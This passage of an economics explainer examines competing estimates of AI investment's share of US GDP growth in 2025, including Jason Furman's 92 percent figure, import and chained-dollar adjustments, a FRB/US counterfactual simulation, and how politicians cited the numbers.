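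Timing also complicates the calculation. Suppose a company imports a $100 server in March and installs it in April. In the first quarter, imports and inventories both rise by $100, which leaves GDP unchanged. In the second quarter, investment rises by $100 and inventories fall by $100, so GDP is again unchanged. An analyst who compares only investment and imports will find that AI subtracted $100 in the first quarter and added $100 in the second.

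Something like this seems to have happened in early 2025, when businesses rushed to import goods ahead of the tariffs. Carpinelli and colleagues report that imports of computers and peripherals grew at an annualized rate of 236 percent in the first quarter, more than twice as fast as investment in computers. In the next two quarters, investment grew faster than imports. This is a good reason to trust Politano's full-year figure more than any single-quarter figure.

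The subtraction also depends on the official data having correct values for both imports and investment. If a company imports a $100 server but the accounts record only $70 of investment, because of the misclassification that Carpinelli and colleagues warn about, AI appears to reduce GDP by $30 when its true effect is zero. The excess of imports over investment fits Politano's worry about missing computer parts, though laptops and re-exports could explain it too. Morningstar estimates AI's contribution to growth at 0.4 points as measured and 0.6 if corrected, which gives a sense of how much such errors might matter.

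Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has them made in Asia, so the price of an imported server includes American design work and profit. If these make up $40 of a $100 server, the accounts should record $40 of service exports, since the foreign manufacturer is in effect using an American design, and GDP should rise by $40. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that the accounts may not record all of this income as exports, in which case official GDP is too low. Even if they do, an estimate that subtracts imported computers without adding back the design income will miss the $40. All estimates that count only trade in goods therefore probably understate what the US earns from the boom.

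Economists rarely subtract imports when they calculate a single sector's contribution to growth. Politano acknowledged this to Ovide but said that AI "is a special case, because so much is imported." His answer is reasonable if the question is how much the United States produced. In Ovide's example, a store buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, so half of the price still counts toward US GDP. Almost none of the price of an imported server does, so the gross figure is far more misleading for servers.

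The net figure is less useful for ranking AI against other sources of growth. Carpinelli and colleagues compare their net figures with consumer spending, which added 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in the first three quarters of 2025. But the consumer figures include spending on imports, and consumers buy plenty of imported goods too. Subtracting those imports would shrink consumer spending's lead over AI, and might reverse it in the first quarter, when the gap was only about 0.1 points.

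## Furman's 92 percent and what growth would have been without the AI boom

On September 27, 2025, Jason Furman, who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, posted on X that information processing equipment and software had made up only 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of the year but 92 percent of GDP growth. Without them, he calculated, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent. Financial analysts and newspapers soon repeated his figures.

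### Reconstructing the 92 percent

Two days before the post, BEA had released its September 2025 data in BEA's *Gross Domestic Product 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025). Furman's growth figures match the inflation-adjusted levels in that release. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, annualized investment in information processing equipment rose by $85.4 billion in chained (2017) dollars and investment in software by $83.7 billion. GDP as a whole rose by $184.5 billion:

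(85.4 + 83.7) ÷ 184.5 ≈ 92 percent

Everything else grew by $15.4 billion, which is 0.07 percent in half a year, or about 0.1 percent annualized.

This method overstates the share, and BEA warns against it in a note under the table. Software prices in the official index had fallen 14 percent since 2017, while prices across GDP had risen 28 percent. A dollar spent on software therefore counted as $1.16 in chained dollars, and an average dollar of GDP counted as $0.78.

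BEA's exact contributions, from the same release, give a lower share:

| Contribution to growth, percentage points | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information processing equipment and software | 1.30 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| Consumer spending | 0.42 | 1.68 | 1.05 |
| Inventories | 2.58 | −3.44 | −0.43 |
| Imports | −4.70 | 5.03 | 0.17 |
| Total GDP growth | −0.6 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

The two categories contributed 1.05 of the 1.6 points, or about two thirds. The rest of GDP grew at roughly 0.5 percent a year, which is weak but not quite the standstill Furman described. Using the later, revised GDP figures, the same contribution would be about half of growth.

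### Why the share was so high

Consumer spending also contributed 1.05 points, so by the same calculation it accounted for two thirds of growth in the first half of 2025. That share and Furman's 92 percent were both so large because inventories, federal spending, housing and business construction together subtracted about 1.1 points from growth.

The rush to import goods ahead of tariffs explains some of this weakness, but less than the first quarter alone would suggest. Imports grew at an annualized rate of 38 percent in that quarter and fell at a rate of 29 percent in the next, so they had almost no effect on growth over the half-year. The rush affected inventories more, as businesses built them up in the first quarter and drew them down in the second. Consumer spending growth also slowed, from a rate of about 4 percent in late 2024 to 0.6 percent in early 2025. Some households had probably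 bought cars and other durable goods early, since those purchases grew at a rate of 13 percent at the end of 2024 and then fell.

Furman's category also covers much more than AI, with software of all kinds making up 55 percent of it. The growth in real software investment depends heavily on the official price index. Businesses spent only about 5 percent more on software in the second quarter than two quarters earlier, but BEA estimated that prices had fallen, so real investment rose 11 percent.

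Furman also did not subtract imports. With imports subtracted, the Bank of Italy economists' figures for the same two categories average about 28 percent of first-half growth.

### Politano's 19 percent and the St. Louis Fed's 39 percent

Apricitas used the same accounts to estimate that computers and software contributed 0.71 points in the second quarter, or 19 percent of growth. Furman's two categories are broader but contributed only slightly more that quarter, at 0.80 points, or 21 percent.

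Nearly all of the gap between 92 and 19 percent therefore has other causes. Furman's use of chained dollars accounts for about 25 of the 73 percentage points. Another 46 come from looking at the whole half-year instead of just the second quarter, when growth was much faster. Only 2 come from counting all information processing equipment instead of just computers. No sensible share can be calculated for the first quarter alone because GDP fell.

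*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, by the St. Louis Fed economists Rubinton and Patro (2026), covers a longer period and adds R&D and data center construction to Furman's categories. They estimated that AI-related investment made up 39 percent of growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Its average contribution was 0.97 percentage points, according to Peerlabs' *Signal Briefing / SB-2026-009* (2026), compared with 0.81 points from information technology in 2000, at the end of the dot-com boom. The economy grew faster in 2000, so technology's share of growth was smaller then.

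The contribution from AI-related investment fell steeply over the three quarters being averaged, from 1.30 points in the first to 0.48 in the third. GDP grew by 4.3 percent in the third quarter, so AI-related investment accounted for about 11 percent of that growth. Axios' *GDP report is a much-needed vote of confidence for the economy* (2025) credited the quarter's growth mainly to consumers, whose spending rose at a 3.5 percent rate. Gizmodo's *AI Added ‘Basically Zero’ to US Economic Growth Last Year* later gave AI's share for the third quarter alone as 39 percent, more than three times the correct figure.

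Rubinton stood by the 39 percent when Ovide asked about it in February 2026, but said it was probably the maximum, since not all of the software, computers and research was for AI. For the same three quarters, Oliver Allen of the forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics attributed only 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5 percent average growth, or 12 percent, to AI-related sectors (Fortune, 2026).

### Furman's caveat

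None of these shares estimates how the economy would have grown without the boom, as Furman himself pointed out. He thought that without it, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more. Very roughly, that extra growth might have made up for about half of what the boom added. If so, his numbers imply that growth would have been around 0.8 percent without the boom, rather than 0.1 percent.

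Coverage of the number mostly left out the caveat. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (Lichtenberg 2025), a Fortune article, quoted the caveat in its body but contradicted it in its headline. In December 2025, the Los Angeles Times ran *U.S. economy was stagnant but for AI* (Wilner 2025), which attributed 92 percent of growth "this year" to investment by California technology companies. BEA reported the strong third quarter five days later. A Richmond Fed magazine also repeated the number without the caveat, and *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells 2026) described the entire category as "AI investments."

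In an interview a few weeks after the post, published by Buyside Digest as *Half Of U.S. Growth Is Just Data Centers & AI*, Furman called the 92 percent a "mechanical accounting exercise." He said that without the data centers, there would have been fewer imports and probably more real estate investment, but also a weaker stock market and so less consumer spending. Weighing these effects, he guessed that the boom was responsible for roughly half of growth.

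### Simulating an economy without the boom

A year later, Furman (2026) replaced the guess with a simulation in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* and got a much smaller answer. He used FRB/US, the model that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. It has 284 equations covering households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets, and economists estimated about 60 of them from decades of data.

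Furman first measured how far spending on computers, communications equipment and data center construction had risen above its 2015–2022 trend. The excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that American companies imported 75 percent of it, with import shares of about 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and 10 percent for construction. That leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP in extra spending on American production.

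In the model, this spending raises employment and incomes, and households spend some of the extra income. Unemployment falls and inflation rises, so the Fed raises interest rates, which reduces housing construction and other investment that depends on borrowing. The economy was already near full employment when the boom began, so it could not expand much without leading the Fed to raise rates.

| Simulated effect by Q3 2026 | GDP | Unemployment rate |
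|---|---|---|
| Data center buildout alone | about 0.3% higher | about 0.1 points lower |
| Buildout and stock market gains | about 0.6% higher | about 0.3 points lower |

The GDP effect of the buildout alone almost equals the domestic part of the spending, so the extra household spending and the investment lost to higher interest rates must have roughly canceled out. The result is therefore very sensitive to the import share, which Furman thinks could be higher than 75 percent. At 85 percent, the domestic part would be only 0.2 percent of GDP.

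Furman's result also depends on how the Fed behaves. He used the model's default rule, in which the Fed gradually adjusts interest rates in response to inflation and how far the economy is above or below capacity. If the Fed had kept rates unchanged, the boom would have been larger. He also assumed that people form expectations from past data, so nobody in the simulation spends more today because they expect AI to make them richer.

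The most important omission from Furman's simulation is productivity gains, whether from using AI or directly from the new data centers. He believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, though he calls the evidence debatable. If he is right, the simulation understates AI's full effect on GDP, but it can still be a fair estimate of the effect of the spending.

These results are effects on the level of GDP rather than its growth rate. The buildout took more than two years to raise GDP by 0.3 percent, so it added about 0.13 percentage points a year to growth. If the stock market's effect built up over the same period, the two together added a little under 0.3 points a year. GDP grew by 2.2 percent in 2025, so that would be about an eighth of a typical year's growth, far below Furman's earlier guess of half. The simulation also leaves out software, which Furman included in his original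 category.

If excess spending stays at the 1.6 percent of GDP that Furman expects by the end of 2026, GDP would be about 0.45 percent higher by the end of 2028 than without the AI buildout. The effect on the level of GDP would then stop rising, so the buildout would no longer add to growth. If spending instead keeps rising by half a percent of GDP each year, the effect would reach about 0.7 percent.

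### Stock market wealth and displaced investment

The stock market accounts for about half of the combined effect in Furman's simulation. Seven companies tied to the buildout produced about two fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT launched. Those seven more than tripled in value, while the rest of the market rose by about half. The seven companies' shareholders spend some of their gains.

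Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, suspects that this effect is larger than that of the investment itself. His *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending* uses an estimate that households spend about 2 cents more for each extra dollar of stock wealth. If their $40 trillion of shares lost a quarter of its value, they would cut spending by about $200 billion a year, or roughly 0.7 percent of GDP. Bivens puts the combined boost from stock wealth and AI investment at a bit under 1 percentage point of GDP growth, well above Furman's result. But this rough estimate doesn't allow for the Fed cutting interest rates in response to weaker spending.

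Estimating how much of the stock market's rise is due to AI requires judgment. Some of these companies would have gained value anyway, since most had large, growing businesses before ChatGPT.

Displaced investment, by contrast, would reduce the AI boom's contribution to growth. Furman reports that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. After adjusting for costs, factory construction fell 22 percent over the past year, and office and warehouse construction each fell 13 percent. Data centers may have crowded out other projects, but tariffs and the end of an earlier boom in factory building could also explain the declines. The drop in investment of 0.7 percent of GDP is more than twice the domestic part of the AI boom, so if even half of it were displacement, the buildout would have added almost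 nothing to GDP. FRB/US accounts for displacement through interest rates but probably not through shortages of electricity or electricians.

### Comparing investment with its old trend

Panday and Gruenwald, economists at the financial data company S&P Global, used a simpler counterfactual in which AI-related investment grew in line with its 2011–2022 trend. They estimate that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5 percentage points larger than it would have been in that case. They counted data center and power construction, information processing equipment, software, and research and development as AI-related investment.

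That is more than Furman found for the buildout alone, and for a date more than a year earlier. Most of the difference probably comes from software and research, which Furman's simulation leaves out and American workers largely produce. A comparison with trend also assumes that interest rates and spending on everything else would have been the same without the boom.

Panday and Gruenwald also attribute 80 percent of the first half's growth in private domestic demand to data centers and related technology. This figure is closer in kind to Furman's 92 percent than to an estimate of what growth would have been without the AI boom. Private domestic demand leaves out trade, so imports are not subtracted and imported servers count in full.

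### How politicians used the figures

In November 2025 President Trump posted that AI investment was helping to make the US economy the "HOTTEST" in the world and that overregulation by the states threatened this "Growth Engine." Republicans in Congress were then considering overriding state AI laws, and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise was trying to add such a measure to a defense bill, according to Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025). In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws it considers harmful. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), repeats the growth argument.

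Trump didn't cite a percentage, but Gizmodo points out that Furman's and the St. Louis Fed's figures lent the argument credibility. The figures support only part of it, because even if AI investment had produced 92 percent of growth, they wouldn't show how much of that investment a state law would prevent. A disclosure rule in Colorado, for example, might have no measurable effect on how many servers Microsoft buys.

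In November 2025, David Sacks, Trump's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026, warned that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession. He cited a Wall Street Journal report that AI investment had accounted for nearly half of growth in the first half of the year. Asianet Newsable left out the word "growth" and wrote that AI investment was nearly half of GDP, which would make it about ten times the size of Furman's whole category.

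Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 Sacks was attributing 75 percent of first-quarter growth to AI and arguing that stopping AI progress would be "equivalent to halting the U.S. economy." Based on the Federal Reserve economists' estimates, AI's share of growth that quarter was about 56 percent before subtracting imports and 35 percent after. Furman also simulated an end to the boom, in which the extra data center spending stops and the AI stock gains disappear. In the simulation, growth falls by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second. There is no recession, though Furman is not sure the model is right about that.
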